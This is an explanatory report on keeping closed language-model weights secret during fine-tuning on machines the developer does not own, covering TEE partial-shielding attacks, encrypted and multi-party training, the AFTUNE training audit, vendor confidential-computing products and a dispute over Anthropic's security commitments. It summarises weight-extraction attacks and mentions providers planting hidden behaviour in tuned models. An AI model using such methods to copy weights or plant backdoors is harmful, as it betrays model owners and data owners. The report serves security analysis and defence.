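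Using more secret directions helps only to a limited extent. With 256 directions, the attack still matched every column of BERT-base, a small language model. With 512, it matched 99.98% of them, but the rebuilt model was useless, agreeing with the original on 48% of inputs in a test with two possible answers. But BERT-base is only 768 numbers wide, and correcting for 512 directions in a 768-by-768 matrix takes 2 × 768 × 512 multiplications per token, or about 786,000. The original calculation takes about 590,000, so the TEE would do less work by running it without the GPU.

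### Noise from a short list

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a further weakness that doesn't depend on the model having a public relative. It could therefore also affect a model trained from scratch.

Many designs also hide the activations that the TEE sends to the GPU. The TEE adds noise m to the activations a, the GPU calculates (a + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW to recover aW. With fresh noise every time, the TEE would have to calculate mW itself, which is as much work as calculating aW without the GPU. One shortcut is to prepare a small set of noise vectors in advance, ten for example, store the product of each with W, and mix the vectors in new random proportions for every input.

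Every noise mixture comes from the same ten ingredients, so changing their proportions does not make new noise, as had been assumed it would. A host that watches for long enough can learn to tell the noise from everything else. Saini and colleagues tested this on TransLinkGuard, one of the five systems that ArrowMatch had also broken, using the stored noise that they argue it would need for large models. Their attacker controlled everything outside the TEE, could send about 14,300 queries to LLaMA-3 8B, and recovered the secrets of one layer in about 6 minutes. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took about 101 minutes on a single processor thread.

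The rebuilt LLaMA model scored 82.34% on school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It generated 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version that paying customers use. Preparing more noise vectors made the attack take proportionately longer but didn't stop it, and neither did drawing a random subset for each input.

A similar shortcut undermined the checks that two other systems, SOTER and TSQP, use to catch a GPU returning false results. That could matter in training, where a host might want to spoil a model without copying it.

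### Does combining disguises help?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, asked whether the whole approach has a limit. They showed that the weight disguises in a range of published systems are built from four operations:

- shuffling columns
- rescaling columns
- altering a small number of individual weights
- adding a mask made from a few shared directions, as ArrowCloak does

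Any combination of these four operations, in any order, reduces to one standard form. If that form can be broken, so can every disguise built from them.

The tests covered five published systems and one that combined all four operations for disguising weights, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker had the public model, a small amount of labelled data and several differently disguised versions of the same weights. The attacker's copies were on average 1.45 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model, while copies of an unprotected model were 1.46 times as accurate. Combining all four operations protected the model no better than using fewer of them (1.44 times), because every operation leaves some of the original column directions intact.

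One of the five was LoRO, published less than a year earlier. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reported a ratio of 0.94, which would mean that the exposed weights did not help a thief at all, and a running time only 1.49 times the normal one. Zhou and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.45 in their tests.

Zhou and colleagues also found that changing the secrets regularly, which several designers recommend, can weaken protection. Each change gives the host another view of the same weights, and comparing the views can reveal more than any one of them. A developer should therefore test whether regular changes improve security rather than assume they do.

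The study proposes two further operations, which blend columns with one another and rows with one another. With these added, the average ratio fell to 1.00, though individual ratios ranged from 0.78 to 1.31, and one BERT-base layer took about as long to run as with ArrowCloak. But ArrowCloak looked nearly as good in its first paper, and the researchers tested the new operations with the attack they had already built for the older disguises. They make no general claim of security.

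Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose another defence, *Amulet*, with a mathematical proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. It takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected model. Zhou and colleagues didn't test it. A proof is better evidence of security than a failed attack, provided that other people check it, as they did when they found that ArrowCloak's argument was wrong. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that, before their own proposal, the schemes with guarantees were slow and the fast ones were insecure.

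### What carries over to fine-tuning

Most of these systems serve a finished model, so the TEE can disguise the weights once and compute the effects of its noise in advance. If training changes every weight at every step, the TEE has to keep repeating that work. LoRA largely avoids this problem because the developer's weights stay frozen. But training also sends gradients through the GPU, and none of the attack papers measured how much those might add to the leak.

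Wang and colleagues did test models that the owner had tuned with LoRA before disguising them. ArrowMatch worked just as well, with ratios of 1.66 to 1.70 against the five older systems. In that test, the original model was public and the owner wanted to protect the tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the same case in *AegisGuard*, which keeps only the most revealing LoRA matrices in the TEE and moves the others to the GPU to save time. Moving them goes against the lesson of the 2023 study that nothing trained on private data should leave the TEE.

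The hospital's developer has the opposite problem, since its original model is the main secret. Its advantage is that no closely related model is public. The 2023 attacks, ArrowMatch, the attack on ArrowCloak, and Zhou and colleagues' attack all depended on a related public model, and Wang and colleagues accept that the simpler disguises may be adequate without one. The developer would lose this advantage if it based its model on an open one or later released a close relative. Saini and colleagues' result applies whether or not a related model is public.

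The tests are also a poor match for the hospital's task. Except for Saini and colleagues' tests, they mostly used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters that sort texts or pictures into a few categories. A copy that sorts well might still write bad discharge letters. But the attack on ArrowCloak rebuilt the weights almost directly, so there is little reason to expect it to work only on easy tasks.

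A developer that can insist on recent confidential GPUs has little reason to accept partial shielding for training. Partial shielding is mainly an option for older or smaller machines, which the customer often controls. Every study here also assumed that the TEE was secure, and that assumption is hardest to rely on when the customer can open the machine.

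## Can encryption or auditing replace trust in the host?

A TEE protects the weights only until someone breaks the chip. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation allow calculations with secret numbers on ordinary hardware. Their security depends on mathematics, so a host could open the machine and read its memory without learning the secrets. Both are slow, and most systems that use them for fine-tuning protect the data owner but leave the pre-trained weights readable.

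### Calculating with numbers nobody can read

In homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, use a scheme that encrypts a whole number m as a pair (a, b), where

b = a·s + e + Δm

Here s is the secret key, a is a list of random numbers, e is a small random error and Δ is a large scaling factor. The key holder subtracts a·s from b, which leaves Δm + e, then divides by Δ and rounds the error away. Adding two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, and the server can also multiply an encrypted number by one it knows, such as a weight. The errors grow with each operation and eventually make the answer wrong, so long calculations need a slow refresh step called bootstrapping. The security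 depends on the difficulty of a version of learning with errors, the problem that ArrowCloak's designers wrongly believed protected their disguise.

In secure multi-party computation, each party holds a share of every secret number. Suppose numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0. To share the number 7, someone picks 62 at random for the hospital and gives the developer 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps around to 7. The developer learns nothing from 45, since every secret from 0 to 99 is still equally likely. Suppose a second secret, 5, is shared as 31 for the hospital and 74 for the developer. To add the secrets, each party adds its own shares. The hospital gets 93, and the developer gets 119, which wraps around to 19. These results add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum, and neither party has seen the 7 or the 5.

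Multiplying two secrets x and y takes an exchange of messages. A helper first gives the parties shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product uv. The parties then reveal x − u and y − v to each other, which look random, and calculate their shares of xy from

xy = uv + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + (x − u)(y − v)

If the two owners rented cloud servers to hold the shares, anyone who controlled both servers could add the shares together. The owners would then have to trust two hosts not to collude, instead of trusting a single host.

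### Who is protected from whom

Frery and colleagues, at the encryption company Zama, designed their protocol for someone who wants to tune an open model on borrowed machines. With LoRA, each layer's matrix calculation has two parts:

y = W₀x + BAx

The data owner encrypts the activations x, and the server multiplies them by the frozen weights W₀. The data owner decrypts the result, adds BAx, performs the non-linear steps and encrypts the activations again for the next matrix. The server cannot read the text, gradients or LoRA matrices, but it holds W₀ unencrypted.

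This would suit a hospital with an open model and weak hardware. It does not protect a developer's secret model from a cloud company. It would be risky even on the developer's own machines, because the hospital sees each matrix's inputs and outputs separately, and single linear layers are easy to recover exactly.

In the main timing test, one training step for Llama-3.2-1B on a single 16-token text took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU, or about 216 seconds per token. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 letters of 512 tokens would take 35 years. A thousand such GPUs could do it in about 13 days if the work divided perfectly. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted training for only five steps, and the losses were almost identical. They also ran 2,500 unencrypted steps with the same 8-bit rounding, which ended at a perplexity of 1.239, compared with 1.238 at full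 precision. This shows that the rounding is harmless, but not that thousands of encrypted steps would go equally well.

In *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the server does the whole training step on encrypted data, including the loss and the updates. The client runs only the embedding layer and holds the key. The server can read the frozen weights but not the client's data or the trained LoRA matrices. This would suit the developer if it owned the server, because the hospital would receive very little of the model. But if a cloud company owned the server, it could copy the weights. The study assumes an honest-but-curious server and doesn't examine what a client might learn about the model.

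*VeilTune* uses multi-party computation to fine-tune a public model while keeping the data owner's examples and the model owner's LoRA matrices private. The two parties run every training step on secret shares, and only the model owner receives the finished matrices. Training RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, on 32 labelled sentences from film reviews took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and 27.7 hours on a slower connection, with 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party. The resulting model was 86.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training.

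The researchers kept everything in shares because earlier protocols had revealed intermediate results to the data owner. In one of these, a form of split learning, an attacker who knew the public base model and followed the protocol could use the activations from one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the LoRA matrices. The copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Protocols that revealed only output scores allowed about 94% agreement. That figure is less impressive because a model the data owner had trained alone already reached up to 92.2% on the three easier tasks.

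VeilTune is practical partly because its base weights are public, so each party can multiply its shares by them without sending anything. A developer with a secret model would lose that advantage. The closest comparison is full fine-tuning under multi-party computation, in which every weight changes and has to stay in shares. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SecP-Tuning* for the same model and task on their own hardware. It took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes of communication.

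*PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) protects customers' data from the engineers who train a company's models. A transformer turns the data into features, and the engineers train a small network on protected versions of those features. A fully private mode protects the data throughout, while a semi-private mode decrypts the true and predicted labels, which made training with multi-party computation about three times as fast. Homomorphic encryption was much slower than multi-party computation.

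*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase* (Ma, 2025), an earlier thesis by the first author, used the same two software libraries and privacy modes. The transformer ran unencrypted, and only a final layer of about 23,600 parameters (512 inputs and 46 outputs) was trained on encrypted features. Twenty passes through 20,895 pictures of clothing took 66 to 68 hours in the semi-private mode with homomorphic encryption on one processor core, compared with less than 30 seconds unencrypted. The engineers received the trained layer at the end, so the method hid no weights from them.

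| System | What it hides | From whom | Who can read the pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zama's encrypted LoRA | Data, gradients, LoRA matrices | The server | Everyone |
| FELID | Data, updates, LoRA matrices | The server | The server |
| VeilTune | Data; LoRA matrices | The model owner; the data owner | Everyone |
| PriFT | Customers' data | The company's engineers | The company |

### Why training is harder to encrypt than inference

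Luo and colleagues note that most work applying multi-party computation to language models covers only inference, where the overhead has become fairly modest. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports about 3 seconds to run 128 tokens through BERT-large, which is similar in size to RoBERTa-large, on two GPU servers. Each run also needs about 2.5 seconds of preparation and 37 gigabytes of prepared keys.

Both methods handle addition and multiplication well, but a transformer also uses non-linear functions such as softmax. The parties have to approximate these functions with many multiplications or compare numbers bit by bit. In VeilTune's film-review test, softmax and one other non-linear function caused 18.4 of the 25.9 gigabytes of traffic in each step. FELID replaces softmax with a function that is easier to approximate, so the model owner must first retrain the model to work without softmax.

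Training adds a backward pass, which needs the derivative of each non-linear function, and an update to the trained weights. In VeilTune, the backward pass took about a seventh as long as the forward pass, because the parties reused saved results and multiplied by public weights, while in FELID it took about 70% as long. SecP-Tuning avoids the backward pass by trying 20 candidate prompts at each step, but this requires so many forward passes that the film-review task took 8.8 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for VeilTune.

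Calculation errors also do more harm in training than in inference, because they enter the weights and affect every later step instead of spoiling a single answer. VeilTune uses a rounding method that takes little computation but occasionally produces a wildly wrong number. This corrupted about 10% of the steps on film reviews and half of those on longer business reviews. The protocol detects and discards these steps without either party learning which ones they were. With this safeguard turned off, accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

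### Is homomorphic encryption ruled out for large models?

*The Art of Mixology* (2026) calls direct homomorphic fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, "computationally prohibitive". It estimates about 2,820 seconds per example for the model's 28 layers, based on scaling up the results of an earlier system that trained a two-layer model on eight GPUs.

FELID, from November 2026, is eight times faster than that earlier system on the same hardware. It processed a batch of 16 examples in 650 seconds on one H200 GPU, or about 41 seconds per example. Encryption barely affected the scores, but the model again had only two layers, and the examples were at most 128 tokens long. Scaling FELID's time in the same way gives about 4,000 seconds per example for Qwen3-1.7B. This is higher than the older estimate because it assumes one GPU instead of eight. One pass through 10,000 examples would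 take about 470 days on one H200, or about five days on a hundred.

The hospital's task would take even longer, because its letters have 512 tokens and its training needs an encrypted loss over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. FELID only classified pairs of sentences, so it didn't need that calculation. Encrypted fine-tuning is still prohibitive for a large model, but a rich enough data owner could perhaps pay for the computing time for a model with one or two billion parameters.

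Encryption reported on much larger models may cover only a small fraction of the parameters. According to *HE-OFT* (2026), the federated system SHE-LoRA runs on Llama-3.1-70B, but each client encrypts only 0.125% of the parameters and sends the rest of its update unencrypted.

### Checking the work afterwards

The hospital may also worry that the developer won't do the training it was paid for. A provider could make one pass through half the data and charge for three passes through all of it, start from a cheaper model, or let a dishonest employee plant a hidden behaviour. The hospital can't inspect the tuned weights because it never receives them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose an auditing system for this situation, called AFTUNE. In the running case it would work as follows:

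1. Before agreeing any contract, the developer publishes a hash of the base model. The hospital hashes its own letters.
2. The two agree how to divide the training into blocks. One block might cover 4 neighbouring layers for 8 consecutive steps.
3. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs. It stores the activations and gradients at the edges of each block, along with the weights and the optimizer's records at its start and end, and sends the hospital their hashes. These hashes are commitments, because the developer can't alter the stored numbers later without causing a mismatch.
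4. After training, the hospital chooses which blocks to check.
5. A TEE on the developer's side loads each chosen block, checks the stored numbers against the hashes and repeats the calculation. It allows for tiny differences, since processors don't all round in the same way.
6. The hospital learns whether each block passed. The weights never leave the developer's side.

The output of one block is the input to the next, so the developer can't convincingly fake a single block in isolation. The chain of blocks starts from the published model and the hospital's letters.

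The hospital should keep its choice of blocks secret until it has all the hashes. If it checks a random fraction π of the blocks and the developer has tampered with k of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

For Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps. But someone who altered a tenth of the weights at a single step might affect only one block, and checking half the blocks would then have only a 50% chance of catching them. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cuts costs throughout, but much less well against a careful saboteur.

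Recording the evidence added 11% to 36% to training time for language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. With blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, training Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds instead of 63 and produced 146 gigabytes of stored data. Each block took about 48 seconds to check, so checking all of them would take more than an hour and a half in one TEE, though several TEEs could share the work.

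### Correct work and secret weights

AFTUNE doesn't hide the weights from the host. The training machines hold the whole model and the letters in readable form, and the TEE handles only the later checks. If the developer rented those machines, the cloud company could copy the weights during training and still pass every check, because copying them doesn't change the calculation.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee correct work either. In Zama's protocol, the server can't read the letters but could return wrong results, and Frery and colleagues exclude servers that do this from their threat model. Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or needing a TEE. But Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model.

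Auditing can still help the developer protect its weights indirectly. A hospital that can verify the training has one less reason to ask for a copy of the model. The developer could also audit a cloud company it suspected of not doing the training properly.

The audit depends on the TEE, and the provider being audited has physical access to it. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on TEEs from their threat model. They ran their checks on Intel Xeon Gold 5520+ processors, which are fifth-generation Xeons, a generation affected by TEE.fail. A provider that could forge attestation reports from such a chip could also forge a passing audit.

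## How are closed models placed on other parties' machines today?

Closed models already run on machines their developers don't own. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026, vendors also published ways to run a closed model on a customer's own hardware, or in a cloud whose operator isn't supposed to be able to read the model. Examples are NVIDIA's reference architecture, Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted and the Weight Custody Manifest.

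All three send the complete model, encrypted, to a TEE, whereas offsite-tuning and split learning divide it between the parties. The vendors describe all three as ways to run a finished model. The hospital could use one to draft new letters, but it would still need somewhere to train the model on its old letters.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure's owner will steal the weights. *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* is its reference architecture, a detailed blueprint for other companies to build from, for customers who want a closed model on their own machines. NVIDIA last updated it on 1 June 2026.

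The developer supplies the encrypted model and the software image that runs it. The customer starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, and a key service releases the decryption key only after checking the processor, the GPU and the software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* page divides control as follows:

| Party | What it controls | What it shouldn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the contents of the software image, the rules for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
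| Customer | Which data goes in, who may use the model, where answers go, what the system logs | Readable weights, keys or details of the model's design |
| Operator of the machines | The host, its firmware, the network, storage, and whether the machine runs at all | Readable weights, keys or the contents of protected memory |
| Key-release authority | The approved measurements and the key service | Control of the host or the virtual machine |

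If the hospital ran the model on its own server, it would be both the customer and the operator.

The worked example uses products from Fortanix, a security company, to check attestation and store keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* page assigns control of the rules for the model's key to the developer, and infrastructure and availability to the customer. Fortanix sells its products both as an online service and for installation on a customer's premises. Which one the hospital uses matters to the developer because NVIDIA offers no protection against a compromised administrator of the key service.

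The hospital has to trust the developer's software image, because NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against a malicious one. NVIDIA thinks the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, logging rules and permitted network connections, with source review for the most sensitive deployments. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wanted every party to be able to audit the code. The hospital controls the network, so it can block most routes a malicious program might use to send letters out, but it must leave the connections to the key service open.

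The developer faces a bigger problem, because NVIDIA also excludes side channels and physical attacks from its threat model, and the hospital has physical access to the machines on its premises. NVIDIA's *Introduction* still says the developer keeps "exclusive control" of the weights when the model runs there, which is too strong a claim for a design that excludes these attacks.

This worry is practical, because published attacks cover at least three of the four server processor families on the supported hardware list. The four are AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids. Shen and Qin's attack works on Milan, and TEE.fail affects both Intel families. NVIDIA's example server uses a newer AMD processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9555, and TEE.fail achieved less on that generation. A developer using this blueprint should choose its own list of approved processors.

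Training and fine-tuning are explicitly out of scope, according to NVIDIA's *Scope* page.

### Cohere's encrypted vault

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, launched Model Vault Encrypted on 16 September 2026. Model Vault gives each customer a private deployment of a Cohere model on a cloud company's machines. The encrypted version runs the model in a TEE that covers both the processor and the GPU. Customers paid nothing extra for it at launch, as Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

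On its *Security Model* page, Cohere promises that neither it, as the developer, nor the cloud company can read a customer's prompts or the model's answers in this product. Cohere makes no separate promise there about keeping its weights from the cloud company, although the same hardware should help with that too.

If the developer ran the plug-in model inside a vault like this, it couldn't read new patients' notes, which offsite-tuning alone doesn't prevent. But Cohere's documentation describes the vault as an inference service, so the hospital and the developer would have to do the tuning elsewhere.

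Cohere lists four remaining risks:

- side channels in the TEE hardware, such as timing
- attacks that need deep physical access, such as measuring power use or probing the inside of a chip
- observation of traffic, including when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they go to
- loss of service, because the operator can stop the machines

The physical examples make such attacks sound harder than they are, because TEE.fail needed only cheap equipment and did not require opening the chip. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* also claims that copying a TEE's memory would yield "nothing useful" because everything outside the processor is encrypted, but TEE.fail showed this is wrong for an attacker who can watch the encrypted traffic.

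Customers must also trust the chip makers, some closed-source firmware, and Intel's online service for checking attestation reports. Cohere describes the software containers inside the vault as open source, while Kerner reported at launch that publication of the full serving software was still only planned. A Cohere director told Kerner that every request returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts.

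### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format that developers use to specify when a key service may unlock their models. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says the Manifest differs in purpose from products like Cohere's because it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

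Each manifest identifies one set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that the key service requires. The developer and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The manifest comes with the model, so a customer can inspect the conditions before agreeing to host it. The key service accepts only a manifest chosen in advance, because otherwise someone could submit a more lenient one that they had signed themselves.

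The format also covers what happens after the key service has released the key. The program running the model must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop and wipe the key. This would let the developer cut off a hospital whose contract had ended, or withdraw a program with a newly discovered flaw. But it relies on the approved program to obey, and it can't recall weights that someone has already copied. Siddique warns in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the Python code alone doesn't prove that a real system erases the key from memory.

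The public demonstration tests only a small part of the system. Siddique ran it with an approved software measurement, and the key service released a placeholder key. When he changed the measurement, the service refused to release a key. This shows that the decision rule works as written. It doesn't show that the hardware would keep a real model secret, because both requests used synthetic attestation evidence and the program loaded no weights and used no TEE.

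OPAQUE's 91 published tests have a similar limit. They check the CPU evidence against made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE also says it ran the real exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs would be better evidence, but this is the company's own account, and the public demonstration doesn't reproduce them.

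A forged attestation report could meet all of a manifest's conditions, even on real hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges this and cites the published research on physical attacks.

Siddique describes releasing keys to a program that answers requests. One group of tests covers "derivative lineage", which presumably means recording the model from which each fine-tuned or other derived model came. Such a record could help a developer control a fine-tuned model, but the parties would still need a protected place to train it.

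### What fine-tuning customers get

Customers of the main fine-tuning services never hold the tuned model, and OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning shows what this means for them.

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can use their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from anyone on 6 January 2027, and on 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their tuned versions. OpenAI says it may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but a hospital that held the weights could keep running its model without such an arrangement.

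Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, advertised its Foundry service as a place to continue fine-tuning. Customers had to start there by 31 March 2026. Microsoft promised to keep training open for GPT-4o until at least the end of September and to keep the tuned models running until 31 March 2027. The hospital would have gained less than three months over OpenAI's shutdown date, and its tuned model would still have been on another company's machines.

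NVIDIA's reference architecture for closed models leaves out fine-tuning. Its marketing can give the impression that confidential fine-tuning is a standard product, because its confidential AI page mentions safeguarding data and models "during inference and fine-tuning". A developer and a hospital starting from the reference architecture would have to write their own training program, one that both the model's owner and the data's owner approve. Speed isn't the obstacle, judging by Asad and Grunseid's tests on Blackwell GPUs.

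### Could cloud companies reach Claude's weights?

Most developers say little about how they protect weights in other companies' data centres. Anthropic publishes the security standard it sets for itself. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably not meeting it.

The dispute concerned version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under the policy's ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal its weights. The attackers it listed included criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

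1. The policy makes no exception for espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. These companies offer Claude in many regions, so copies of its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to a server.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

He also cited the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper because most of the protections it recommends weren't standard practice in data centres. He thought an attempt was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He complained that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, but he didn't call its choice of hosts especially reckless.

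Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships, and he didn't explain how the protections work. His reply is the closest thing to a company statement in the exchange.

According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that a May 2025 change had dealt with the problem. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its revision log as a minor change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. The policy defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. If a cloud company's executives count as insiders, Anthropic never promised to stop them, but Habryka thought "insiders" could only mean Anthropic's own people.

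Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, at first agreed that the change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He later explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy used different words. On his reading, the policy doesn't exclude an executive who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights, so the standard requires protection against that person. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic had this protection, but said he didn't know all the details.

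Habryka was right that the wording was unclear, since even Karnofsky couldn't explain it. It is harder to judge whether cloud companies could have accessed the weights. Habryka inferred that they could from how ordinary data centres work, but Anthropic could have negotiated inspections, monitoring or special hardware that outsiders don't know about. A cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would also face prosecution and might lose much of its cloud business.

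The evidence about hardware mostly supports Habryka. Researchers had disclosed the TEE.fail attack a month earlier, so even a cloud company that used confidential computing might have been able to bypass it with physical access. Anthropic uses both NVIDIA chips and Google's AI chips, called TPUs. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* says that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025.

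The two sides also cared about different kinds of theft. Karnofsky was mainly worried about terrorists getting a dangerous model, and he didn't think a theft by Microsoft or Google would add much to that risk. That priority is sensible for a policy on catastrophic risks, but a standard written for that purpose gives little assurance to a developer that wants to keep its weights from competitors, especially when some of its hosts build rival models.

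Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but the summary of that commitment describes the security side only as "a number of noteworthy security controls", so the argument over what ASL-3 covers still matters.

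Anthropic recommends stronger security, roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. It says it can't commit to this unconditionally on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments.

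For models that automate research, there is also an exception for developers that accept a credible common safety regime, which wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow its own recommendation without protecting Claude from either of them.
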